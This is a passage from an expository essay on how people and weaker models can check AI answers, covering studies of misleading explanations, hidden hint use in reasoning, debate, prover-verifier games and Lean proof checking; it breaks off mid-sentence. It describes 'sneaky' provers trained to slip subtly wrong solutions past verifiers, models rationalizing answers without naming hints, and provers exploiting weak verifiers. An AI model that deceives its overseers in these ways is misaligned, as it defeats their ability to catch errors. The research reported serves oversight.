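| Right, doubted without justification | 0.872 | 0.889 |
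| Right, accepted without justification | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| Balanced verifiability | 0.854 | 0.823 |
| The model's own accuracy | 66% | 82% |

The model got better at the problems, and its remaining mistakes got harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every response more fluent, including the wrong ones, which removes signs of error that readers could have used. But an improving model also stops making its easiest mistakes, so the later errors may have been harder to spot for that reason alone. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

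The overall score fell only on the word problems. It rose on the three other tests, for both Tulu and a second model. But on all four tests and for both models, readers became worse at rejecting wrong answers they could catch unaided (by 2 to 6 points) and better at accepting right answers they had doubted. Preference training seems to have made the justifications more convincing for right and wrong answers alike, and the overall score rose or fell depending on which effect was larger.

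Stronger models generally scored lower. On the word problems, OLMo 2 7B got 75% right and scored 0.760, while DeepSeek-V3 got 96% right and scored 0.569. When a reader would have accepted a wrong answer without a justification, the justification led the reader to reject it 47% of the time for OLMo and 7% of the time for DeepSeek. Here too, a strong model's few errors are probably on the trickiest questions. Llama 4 Maverick was a clear exception. On competition mathematics, it had the highest score of the seven models (0.833) and got 90% of the problems right, which shows that a model can be both accurate and easy to check.

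Changing the style of the justifications did not reliably help. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite them as numbered steps, in a more professional tone, or more simply, and all three changes lowered scores on the word problems. Adding expressions of doubt where a model was least confident hardly helped either, because models are often confident when they are wrong.

Two methods did work, and both added information from outside the original response. For mathematics, a model compared the response with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. This raised balanced verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08, but the method did not work consistently for factual questions. For those, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim, and notes in the text marked the ones it found false or could not verify. This raised the score by 0.03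 to 0.09. But a reader who relies on these notes has to trust the fact-checker, and a trustworthy one is hard to find when the model under review is the most knowledgeable one available.

### A lower bar for acceptance

Adding an explanation, with nothing else changed, produces the same shift toward agreement. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that judge answers to questions about images, such as medical scans and charts. The models received the image, the question and a proposed answer, which was right in 84 cases and wrong in 96. Sometimes they also received an explanation by GPT-5.4 mini that supported the answer.

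| | No explanation | Plain explanation | Step-by-step reasoning | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two things that could have changed: how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones (*d*′) and how much it took for them to accept an answer (*c*). If *R* is the share of wrong answers rejected and *F* the share of right answers rejected, then

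$$d'=z(R)-z(F),\qquad c=\tfrac12\left[z(R)+z(F)\right]$$

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For the average rates in the table, a plain explanation moves *d*′ only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers *c* from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges could tell right from wrong about as well as before. They had become easier to satisfy.

An overseer who is 70% sure of an answer should become about 76% sure if an average judge accepts it without seeing an explanation, and about 74% sure if the judge accepts it after seeing one, so the judge's acceptance isn't much help either way. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points with explanations, which understates the problem because the judges accepted many more wrong answers. They accepted more than a third of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation once a plausible one was added.

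Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, and the more rhetorical arguments misled judges no more than the plainer ones did. The arguments misled judges because they supported the particular answer being judged. Generic filler made judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from a different question made them much stricter. Warning the judges to be careful, or having them solve the problem first, gave limited and inconsistent protection.

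Two of the six proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although plausible explanations did mislead Luna on a second set of questions. A bad explanation can reveal an error to a reader who is able to check it against the image.

### Reasons that omit the real one

In experiments by Mirtaheri and Belkin, models often switched to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, which suggests that readers who cannot check an answer may struggle to notice when a model is rationalizing. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag in the prompt that marked one choice as correct, or an answer that the model had supposedly given already. The last kind was the most effective. Models followed hints least often on algebra problems and more often on commonsense questions, where it is easier to make a case for more than one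 answer.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then kept only the responses that never mentioned the hint. For two of the three models, a classifier could still recover the hinted choice from the internal activations at the end of the reasoning more than 86% of the time, compared with 20–25% for guessing. In one case they examined closely, the hint was easy to recover at the start, almost undetectable in the middle and easy to recover again near the end, so the model seems to have returned to it just before answering.

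They also set the harder task of distinguishing answers that depended on the hint from answers the model would have given anyway. The classifier did this better than GPT-5 nano, which read the hinted question and the full written reasoning. GPT-5 nano is a small model, and a better reader might have noticed more. The models under study were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and real influences on a decision are seldom as explicit as a planted hint. The frequencies are therefore weak evidence about current frontier models.

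### One adviser or two opponents

Debate is supposed to help by giving an opponent a motive to point out what an adviser omits. Experimenters usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time.

In early experiments, debate improved judges' accuracy in one setting, where the advisers could read a long passage that the judge could not see (Michael and colleagues, 2023; Khan and colleagues, 2024). According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the human judges' errors under consultancy in Michael and colleagues' experiments occurred because consultants obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that, in Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

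Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate's advantage shrank on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where judges could see everything for themselves. Reviewing this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters showing judges text that the judges could not otherwise read. They also point out that consultancy can be an artificially weak comparison, since it forces the adviser to defend answers it would not have chosen.

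*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied a subject on which people already had opinions. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical views, judged factual claims in 896 sessions. GPT-4o played the advisers and could cite sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant. Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views. Among skeptics, it was under five points and could have been due to chance.

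Their consultancy results show how much evidence a one-sided case provides. Consultants with the right answer won over judges who had disagreed 75% of the time, while consultants with the wrong answer talked judges out of the right one 51% of the time. Across all sessions, judges ended up agreeing with 84% of the consultants who were right and 63% of those who were wrong. At those rates, someone who was 70% sure of a claim, and then heard that a consultant had convinced such a judge of it, should become about 76% sure.

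Elasky and colleagues had a model propose its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argue for it, instead of assigning it a position. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The judge, a weaker model, could see the whole problem. The researchers scored how well the judge identified both right and wrong solutions, using a 100-point scale that doesn't reward always agreeing. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairings of models and made no difference for the other two.

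The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the pairings that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic. This pattern is plausible, but it rests on only five pairings. It extends Fok and Weld's idea to critics. A critic might name an input on which a program fails, and that input serves as a certificate of the error because the judge can work through it. Letting the two sides rebut each other added no measurable benefit, so a single critique gave most of the benefit without the extra exchanges.

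*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with people, but its results are less decisive than its title. The study recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the advisers. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Among those who read a debate and judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

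After the debate, 53 of 92 judges chose the right answer, which is close enough to the 50% expected from guessing that chance could explain it. Chance could also explain the nine-point difference from the consultancy group. The debate group had also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The experiment gives good evidence that debate moved misinformed people toward the truth, but much weaker evidence that it left them able to judge the claims.

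Combining several people's verdicts by vote raised group accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Giving more weight to more confident judges raised it to 65.3%, from a slightly higher start. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of roughly the most confident quarter.

Some model judges did better after reading debates, and others did worse. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop that could be chance), and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When copies of one model discussed a debate in a panel, a lone judge with the right answer gave in more often than a lone judge with the wrong one. In panels of different models, a lone judge with the wrong answer gave in more often. Developers who want to use weaker models as judges therefore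 can't assume that a debate will help those models, and would have to test each one.

### Long and contested decisions

Experimenters can count readers' mistakes only if they know the right answers, so they choose mathematics problems, exam questions and claims that experts have already checked. Nobody could compute balanced verifiability for a hospital's decision to close a ward, because that requires sorting decisions into right and wrong, and people disagree about whether the closure was right even after it has happened. If a justification changes someone's mind about the closure, experimenters can't use any of the measures above to determine whether it corrected a mistake or caused one.

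Real decisions also take longer. The fact-checkers had five minutes per claim, and Carro and colleagues limited debaters to three turns of 100 words. A hospital board may have months, expert staff and local opponents eager to find faults, which could make it a better judge than a paid volunteer online. But the system advising it has far more material to select from, and the board can check a smaller share of what it reads. These experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

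The volunteers had good reason to be suspicious, since typically between a quarter and a half of the advice they saw was wrong. Someone overseeing a system that is right 98% of the time sees one bad recommendation in fifty and may never learn which it was. Balanced verifiability can correct a score for the imbalance between good and bad recommendations, but it doesn't measure how carefully a person will read the fiftieth justification after 49 good ones.

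The advisers were mostly ordinary models following a prompt. Nobody had trained them on these readers' reactions, and readers might make more errors than the experiments found if the advisers were trained that way.

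## Experiments that train models to be checkable

Prover-verifier games train two models together. The prover learns to write justifications that the verifier accepts, while the verifier learns to reject the ones that misled it. If training succeeds, the prover can keep convincing the verifier only with justifications that the verifier can check. Anil and colleagues introduced these games in 2021 with small neural networks. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used a version with language models and tested the results on people.

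### Why the verifier moves first

In one of the early games, a 10 × 10 image of red and blue squares contains a single plus sign, and the verifier has to say whether the plus sign is blue. The prover sees the whole image, but the verifier can examine only part of it, so it relies on the prover to tell it where to look. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, and the prover earns one when the verifier answers "blue".

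The networks learned to use something close to a certificate without being told how to communicate. The prover sends the location of the blue plus, and the verifier checks that location. When the plus is red, the prover sends the location of the most convincing patch it can find, which the verifier checks and rejects.

A verifier can score well in training without checking anything, for example by learning a pattern that reveals when the prover is misleading it. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier, then kept training the prover against it and also searched directly for messages that would fool it. The verifier resisted almost perfectly, while one trained with a fully cooperative prover was fooled by every attack.

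The order of commitment turned out to be essential. Suppose half of the images contain a blue plus, and the prover's loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the verifier gives to "blue". If the prover has to fix its strategy first, the verifier adapts to it. An informative prover would let the verifier learn to give 99% to blue images and 1% to red ones, which costs the prover an average of

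$$\tfrac12\left(-\ln 0.99-\ln 0.01\right)\approx 2.31$$

If the prover sends the same useless message every time, the verifier's accuracy can be no better than 50%, and the prover's loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69. So a prover that moves first does best by sending useless messages.

If the verifier moves first and commits to the rule "answer blue only if there is a blue plus at the location I receive", the prover gains nothing from useless messages. Its best reply is to send the true location of a blue plus whenever there is one. The verifier also has to commit before it sees the image. Otherwise "always answer blue" would be a perfect strategy for a blue image, and the verifier would never need to learn to check.

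Game theorists call the result a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. The leader commits to a strategy knowing that the follower will make its best reply, and neither can gain by changing. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier leads, a pair of strategies is a Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if it is complete and sound. Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar theorem for problems with many possible answers. If some wrong solution could pass, a dishonest prover would switch to it, so the players would not be in equilibrium.

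The theorem assumes provers that can produce any possible solution, which language models can't do. It also doesn't show that training will reach the equilibrium, and nobody has a guarantee that it will for neural networks.

### The training loop

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school word problems, whose answers a program can check. The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main runs the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. The team split the problems in half so that the two models never trained on the same ones. Each round went as follows.

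1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem in the verifier's half, and the program marks them by their final answers.
2. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
3. The prover practises on its own half by reinforcement learning, under two different instructions. As the *helpful* prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. As the *sneaky* prover, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
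4. The new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, join the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models restart from their original weights, so only the data carries over.

The verifier trains first in each round, as in the theorem. But it learns only from attacks that earlier provers found, while the theorem assumes a verifier that accounts for every possible reply from the prover.

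The details of the reward mattered. The team shifted the verifier's scores for each batch of solutions so that they averaged zero, then rewarded the prover as in this example:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward as helpful prover | Reward as sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Incorrect | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | −3 | −1 | −1 |

Under the rule in the table, the prover loses 1 point for a solution with a below-average score, whether or not it is correct, so nothing else counts unless the solution is convincing. The more obvious rule, which rewards convincingness only if the answer suits the prover's role, worked worse. The team suggests that the helpful and sneaky provers drifted into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without following the mathematics. This is supported by tests with a tiny classifier, which could distinguish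 the two provers throughout training under the obvious rule. Under the rule in the table, it could distinguish them in the early rounds but did no better than chance in the last.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75.

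The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to attack them, using three different reward rules. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three attacks for 8,000 training steps. Against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until the last round.

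### What human checkers could catch

For comparison, the team trained the prover only to give correct answers. It became good at the problems, but it began writing longer solutions and working through each problem in several ways. Its solutions eventually became mostly unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

To measure the effect on readers, the team asked 75 contractors to judge a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, with 45 seconds for each. According to OpenAI, the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the heavily optimized model as on those from the less optimized one. They were also slower, and their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where an overseer most needs to catch mistakes.

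The game reversed this. As the rounds went on, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, the contractors did as well as they had with the original model, which solved far fewer problems. This is the most encouraging result in the field because the training used a small language model in place of human readers, with no human judgements of legibility, and the benefit still carried over to people.

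Because the contractors had only 45 seconds per solution, the study can't fully separate solutions that are hard to follow from solutions that are too long to read in that time. More importantly, the wrong solutions in the game condition were the helpful prover's own mistakes. The study therefore didn't test soundness for human readers, which would have required the contractors to judge solutions written to fool them.

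Kirchner and colleagues had tried that only in an earlier pilot, with ten contractors who had a minute per solution. The contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell in later rounds. The team warned that the pilot was potentially flawed, because contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month and could have improved with practice or grown tired. Fatigue might explain the decline, while practice would have made it look smaller. If the decline is real, the procedure that makes one prover easier to check also makes the other better at deceiving people. The team proposed using the sneaky prover's solutions to train models that find errors, which seems sensible, but someone would still have to keep that prover under control.

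### Verifiers that were too small or too large

Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. Asked for the age of Shawna's father, one prover wrote several times that it would define some useful concepts, calculated that 3 × 5 is 190, and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". Perhaps a verifier this weak cannot check the solutions at all, so the prover learns to write nonsense that it scores highly.

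A verifier as large as the prover also failed. The prover solved many problems, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to it. They could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused either failure. The human judgements for the equal-sized pair also came from the flawed pilot.

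If the pattern holds, developers will have to choose a verifier carefully, and it is unclear how the choice should change as provers improve. A developer can enlarge the verifier to keep pace with the prover, but the verifier stands in for people, and a larger one might accept arguments that no person could follow.

### The price in accuracy

The model trained for correctness alone solved about 80% of the test problems, and the model trained in the game solved about 60%. This 20-point gap is the legibility tax. OpenAI also described the gap in terms of improvement, saying that the game achieved half as much as training for correctness did.

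Is that price worth paying? Suppose contractors misjudge 30% of the solutions from the more accurate model and 15% of those from the more legible one, roughly the ratio that OpenAI reported. These error rates are invented, but they show what is at stake in 1,000 problems:

| | Trained for correctness | Trained in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 800 | 600 |
| Correct solutions accepted | 560 | 510 |
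| Wrong solutions accepted | 60 | 60 |

The legible model gives twice as many wrong answers, but the contractors' error rate is half as high, so they accept the same number of wrong answers from both models. They also get fewer right answers from the legible one. On these numbers, a user who cared only about honest mistakes would do better with the illegible model.

The case for legibility is stronger when overseers can't rely on a model's usual accuracy, perhaps because the model is working on unfamiliar problems or might be trying to mislead them. If all of a model's answers on some topic were wrong, the contractors would accept 30% of them for the first model and 15% for the second. That assumes the contractors catch deliberate deception as often as honest mistakes, which the main study didn't test.

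The 20 points may also overstate how much accuracy a model must lose to become legible. Kirchner and colleagues used the prover's working as its justification, so any pressure to write clearly also limited how it could think. They also noted that they could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but more legible. The helpful and sneaky provers were a single network given two different instructions, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy dropped at the end of each round.

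### Separating the solver from the translator

One way to avoid the legibility tax is to have one model solve the problem, without requiring its solution to be legible, and another write the justification. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this, and Yegon Kim and Juho Lee tried it in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, published in February 2026. They trained a *solver* for correctness alone and then froze it. A *translator* rewrote the solver's working for a small verifier, keeping the same final answer. A sneaky translator argued for a wrong answer, and training proceeded in rounds as before.

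| Model | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator gave the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost, but the design nearly guarantees this. Whether the translations are easier to check does need testing, and Kim and Lee ran no experiment with human readers.

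The 35-point gap with the older game is also weak evidence of the size of the tax. The researchers used small models (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier), changed several parts of the older method and stopped it after four rounds. They also point out that the older method's prover had to write a proof without reasoning first, which could be another main cause of its low score.

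One sample translation gives some reason for concern. In the problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the solver must find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator wrote that the library lent 42 books on the first day and 126 on the second, then gave the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps but gave the answer 126. The two texts differ in substance only in their last line, so the reader has to do the addition to tell which is right. The training evidently allowed this omission, though one example can't establish how common such omissions are.

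The translator is a rationalizer in the sense used here, because it justifies an answer the solver has already chosen. A "faithful" translator only has to keep that answer, and the reasons it gives may have played no part in the solver's work. This is harmless if the verifier is sound, because no justification for a wrong answer would pass. It becomes a problem if the translator learns to get wrong answers past the verifier.

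Kim and Lee's reward gives the translator a reason to make wrong answers convincing, although they meant it to discourage this. When the solver is wrong, an above-average score from the verifier counts against the translator. But a below-average score loses the translator 2 points whether the solver is right or wrong. The translator writes four versions at a time and their scores are standardized, so none can be more than about 1.7 above the average. Even when the solver is wrong, then, every above-average version earns more than every below-average one.

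A translator can also remove useful evidence. The solver's rough reasoning might contain a contradiction or an abrupt change of method that would alert a careful reader, and a tidy rewrite could hide it. Overseers who use a translator should probably also keep the solver's original reasoning, even if they can read only some of it.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

In all of these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) let a learned verifier question the prover over several rounds. In theory, a fast verifier can then check everything that Shamir's theorem covers, instead of only claims with short written proofs. They also found that the equilibrium result of Anil and colleagues holds only if the prover never randomizes.

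Their theorem restores the link between equilibria and valid proofs only if the players minimize the verifier's worst-case error, whereas ordinary training minimizes average error. A verifier that is right about 99% of programs could still accept a particular faulty program every time, and a dishonest prover would look for that program.

In Hammond and Adam-Day's first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs (networks of points and lines) are the same apart from their labels. The verifier can choose a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Verifiers that could question the prover learned to answer almost perfectly. The one-message game brought no improvement, and neither did two protocols with a second prover. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the task, which has a simple solution that involves questioning one prover.

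The second experiment was closer to real oversight. GPT-4o acted as the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o mini, as the verifier, had to decide whether a Python program met its description. Half of the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, questioning one or two provers improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone.

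Part of that gain came from a poor baseline. The verifier trained alone initially rejected too many programs, and training it only on its own correct verdicts made this bias worse. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected for this, the lone verifier's accuracy rose considerably, while the accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little. The correction also reduced the share of programs that verifiers got wrong on all ten attempts, most noticeably for debate. They caution that the method should not yet count as a guarantee of safety, and that it involves training powerful models to mislead weaker ones.

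### How legible are reasoning models?

Developers now commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, the same kind of training that made solutions unreadable in the OpenAI experiment. Researchers disagree about whether it has the same effect on larger models, and later work has not supported one widely cited result.

Jose (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that DeepSeek R1 and some other models often lapsed into nonsense before giving a coherent answer. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the R1 experiment with a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, the share of highly illegible responses fell from about 20% to zero, and R1 answered more questions correctly. Jose accepted that a faulty hosting setup had probably contaminated the original data. Some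 of the other findings may still hold, but the R1 figures are no longer good evidence that training for correctness produces gibberish.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, took reasoning that had led to a right answer, cut it off at many points, and had a much weaker model finish the problem from each one. Reasoning scores well if the weak model often succeeds, which is a more useful measure than whether the text looks strange. Across 12 open models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and scored second to last. But Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the next most accurate, scored highest, so high accuracy doesn't always come with a low score.

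In mathematics, the score also predicted how well weak models could check the reasoning. A weak model that flagged reasoning as wrong was more often right when the reasoning came from a high-scoring model. On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length, probably because the weak models didn't know enough science to confirm the facts, however clear the writing was. The study had no human readers and left out proprietary models, whose developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning.

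A separate experiment suggests that some of the loss is avoidable. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 puzzle-like tasks. They removed the final answer from the written reasoning and asked another model to work it out, both with and without seeing the question. If the two replies agreed, the reasoning counted as *sufficient*. Training for correct answers alone lowered sufficiency on 17 of the 40 tasks. Where the reasoning was both insufficient and unimportant to the answer after training, models trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well.

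Rewarding sufficiency increased it without lowering accuracy. On eight hard tasks, showing the model at least 64 worked examples before the main training helped even more, raising both sufficiency and final accuracy well above their levels without the examples.

But the sufficiency measure compares the reader's two replies with each other and not with the correct answer, so a clear argument for a wrong answer can get a perfect score. Yu and colleagues showed that a model can be made to write out its steps without losing accuracy, but they did not show that this makes its mistakes easier to catch, which was the reason for accepting a legibility tax.

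### Is the tax unavoidable?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, offer a proof that it is. They define a model's *language drift* as its average distance from human language,

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P^{(HL)}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\right]$$

where *x* is a question, *π* is the model, *P*^(HL) is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, and *D*_KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Their first theorem states that training on final answers alone puts no limit on drift, since the reward ignores the reasoning. That is convincing, though it shows only that drift is possible. Another theorem states that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn, and from this they conclude that developers can't preserve readable reasoning without harming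 performance.

The definition is too broad to support that conclusion. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and make one particular mistake the other 10%. A model writes the same reasoning that people do, but makes the mistake with probability *ε*. Its drift on this question is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{1-\varepsilon}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}$$

This measure of drift from human language is about 0.37 when the model errs once in a thousand attempts and 1.06 when it errs once in a million, and it grows without limit as the model approaches perfection. A model therefore drifts by this measure simply by making fewer mistakes than people, even if every sentence it writes is perfectly clear.

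Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that human-like reasoning would lead to wrong answers on problems too hard for people. A model that gets those problems right must therefore either reason differently or use the same words to mean something else. But reasoning that differs from ours can still be legible. Mathematicians can check a new proof of an old conjecture even though it is unlike anything people had written before.

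They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish how much drift a useful level of performance requires. Experiments are better evidence for that. DeepSeek's developers found that penalizing R1-Zero for mixing languages made its reasoning more readable but lowered its performance. Together with the OpenAI results, this suggests that some training methods do incur the tax. The sufficiency experiments suggest that other methods can avoid at least part of it.

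### Untried attacks and missing answers

A learned verifier's soundness is known only from the attacks people have tried. If 300 attacks all failed, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar attacks would succeed. That estimate wouldn't apply to a different kind of attack, and a dishonest prover may need only one success. Self-proving models don't have this weakness because their verifiers are written by hand.

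The other main restriction is that training needs known answers. The OpenAI team used them to reward both provers and to train the verifier. Kim and Lee used them for the solver and also showed them to the sneaky translator. Hammond and Adam-Day needed to know which programs had bugs.

In one variant, Kirchner and colleagues left correctness out of the prover's reward and rewarded it only for a high score from the verifier. The prover's accuracy improved at first, but where it learned to exploit the verifier, fewer than one in five of its answers were correct. The team could repair the verifier after each round because the program still marked the solutions as right or wrong. Without an answer key, they would not have known which of the convincing solutions were wrong.

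For problems with no trusted answers, Kirchner and colleagues suggest relying on signals such as whether a model's answers are consistent. Consistency is easy to measure, but a model can make the same mistake every time. They also hope that models trained to write checkable solutions where answers are known will do so where answers are not known. Their experiments used a single dataset and did not test this. Sullivan and Koller found that separate training runs on the same model and data produced different ways of writing. This is slight evidence against such transfer, because a verifier trained on one model's solutions may be worse at checking another's.

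Researchers could test whether checkability carries over to other fields by training a model on mathematics, then measuring how often readers catch deliberate errors in areas such as legal or medical advice. This test would be limited to questions that experts can already answer.

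## Formal certificates in mathematics and software

A proof assistant checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, so it needs no answer key and works just as well on problems that nobody has solved. People write the checking program by hand, so its soundness doesn't depend on which attacks appeared during training. But someone has to write the claim and every step of its proof in a formal language, which used to take experts years. In 2026 AI systems began doing this in bulk, and people had to decide how far to rely on certificates for arguments they couldn't follow themselves.

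### What the kernel checks

Here is a small theorem in Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians:

```
theorem even_add (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement that if *a* and *b* are each twice some whole number, then so is *a* + *b*. The rest is the proof. Its first two lines introduce *k* and *m* as the halves of *a* and *b*, and its last line gives *k* + *m* as half of the sum. The command `omega` runs a program that works out the remaining arithmetic.

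Lean expands these lines into a much longer object in which every step cites a rule, an axiom or an earlier theorem. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each step. The `omega` program may contain bugs, and a language model may have found the proof by trial and error, but neither matters if the kernel accepts the result. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean is a large program but only the kernel has to be trustworthy. People can also export a proof and check it with a different program.

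An author can get an unproved claim past the kernel by marking a gap in the proof with `sorry` or by adding an *axiom*, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean will list both on request. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so an unfamiliar one is easy to spot.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category and recommends stricter checks for them, without making any claim about the AI's intent. The recommended standard is the same as for an interactive proof, which has to hold whatever the prover does.

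### The 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, each with "OpenAI" as its only author. Its models had spent an average of three hours on each result, according to the mathematician Benjamin Friedman in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). The company presented the problems as solved before outside mathematicians could read the solutions. It also supplied Lean code for 290 theorems.

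A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean code prevents errors, because at the same retraction rate, only about two of the 290 papers with code would have been retracted by now. Finding none could easily be luck.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, lists four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a paper.

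| Question | What might be wrong | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the one in the paper? | The code proves something else | Read the statement and its definitions |
| Does the code compile? | Lean rejects it, or nobody has run it | Run it, in isolation from other files |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | It has a gap, an extra axiom or an altered definition | Compare it with a separate copy of the statement |
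| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? | The kernel accepts an invalid step | Run other kernels |

A computer can do most of the work of checking a formal proof. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a tool called *comparator* takes a file with the statement, a file with the proof and a list of permitted axioms, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement using only those axioms. But only a reader who knows both the mathematics and Lean can judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

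*The Footprint Moved*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website written by a language model, applies the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's pages. After repairs to two files that no longer compiled, six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files prove. The test was small and the site ran it on itself, though the errors were where one would expect them, in the wording around the proofs.

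According to the Xena post, people have not yet put many of the OpenAI papers through all these tests. The post gives no reason to expect failures.

### The specification gap

A formal statement can differ from what people meant by it, and this difference is the *specification gap*. Xena's example is a misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The Lean version amounts to

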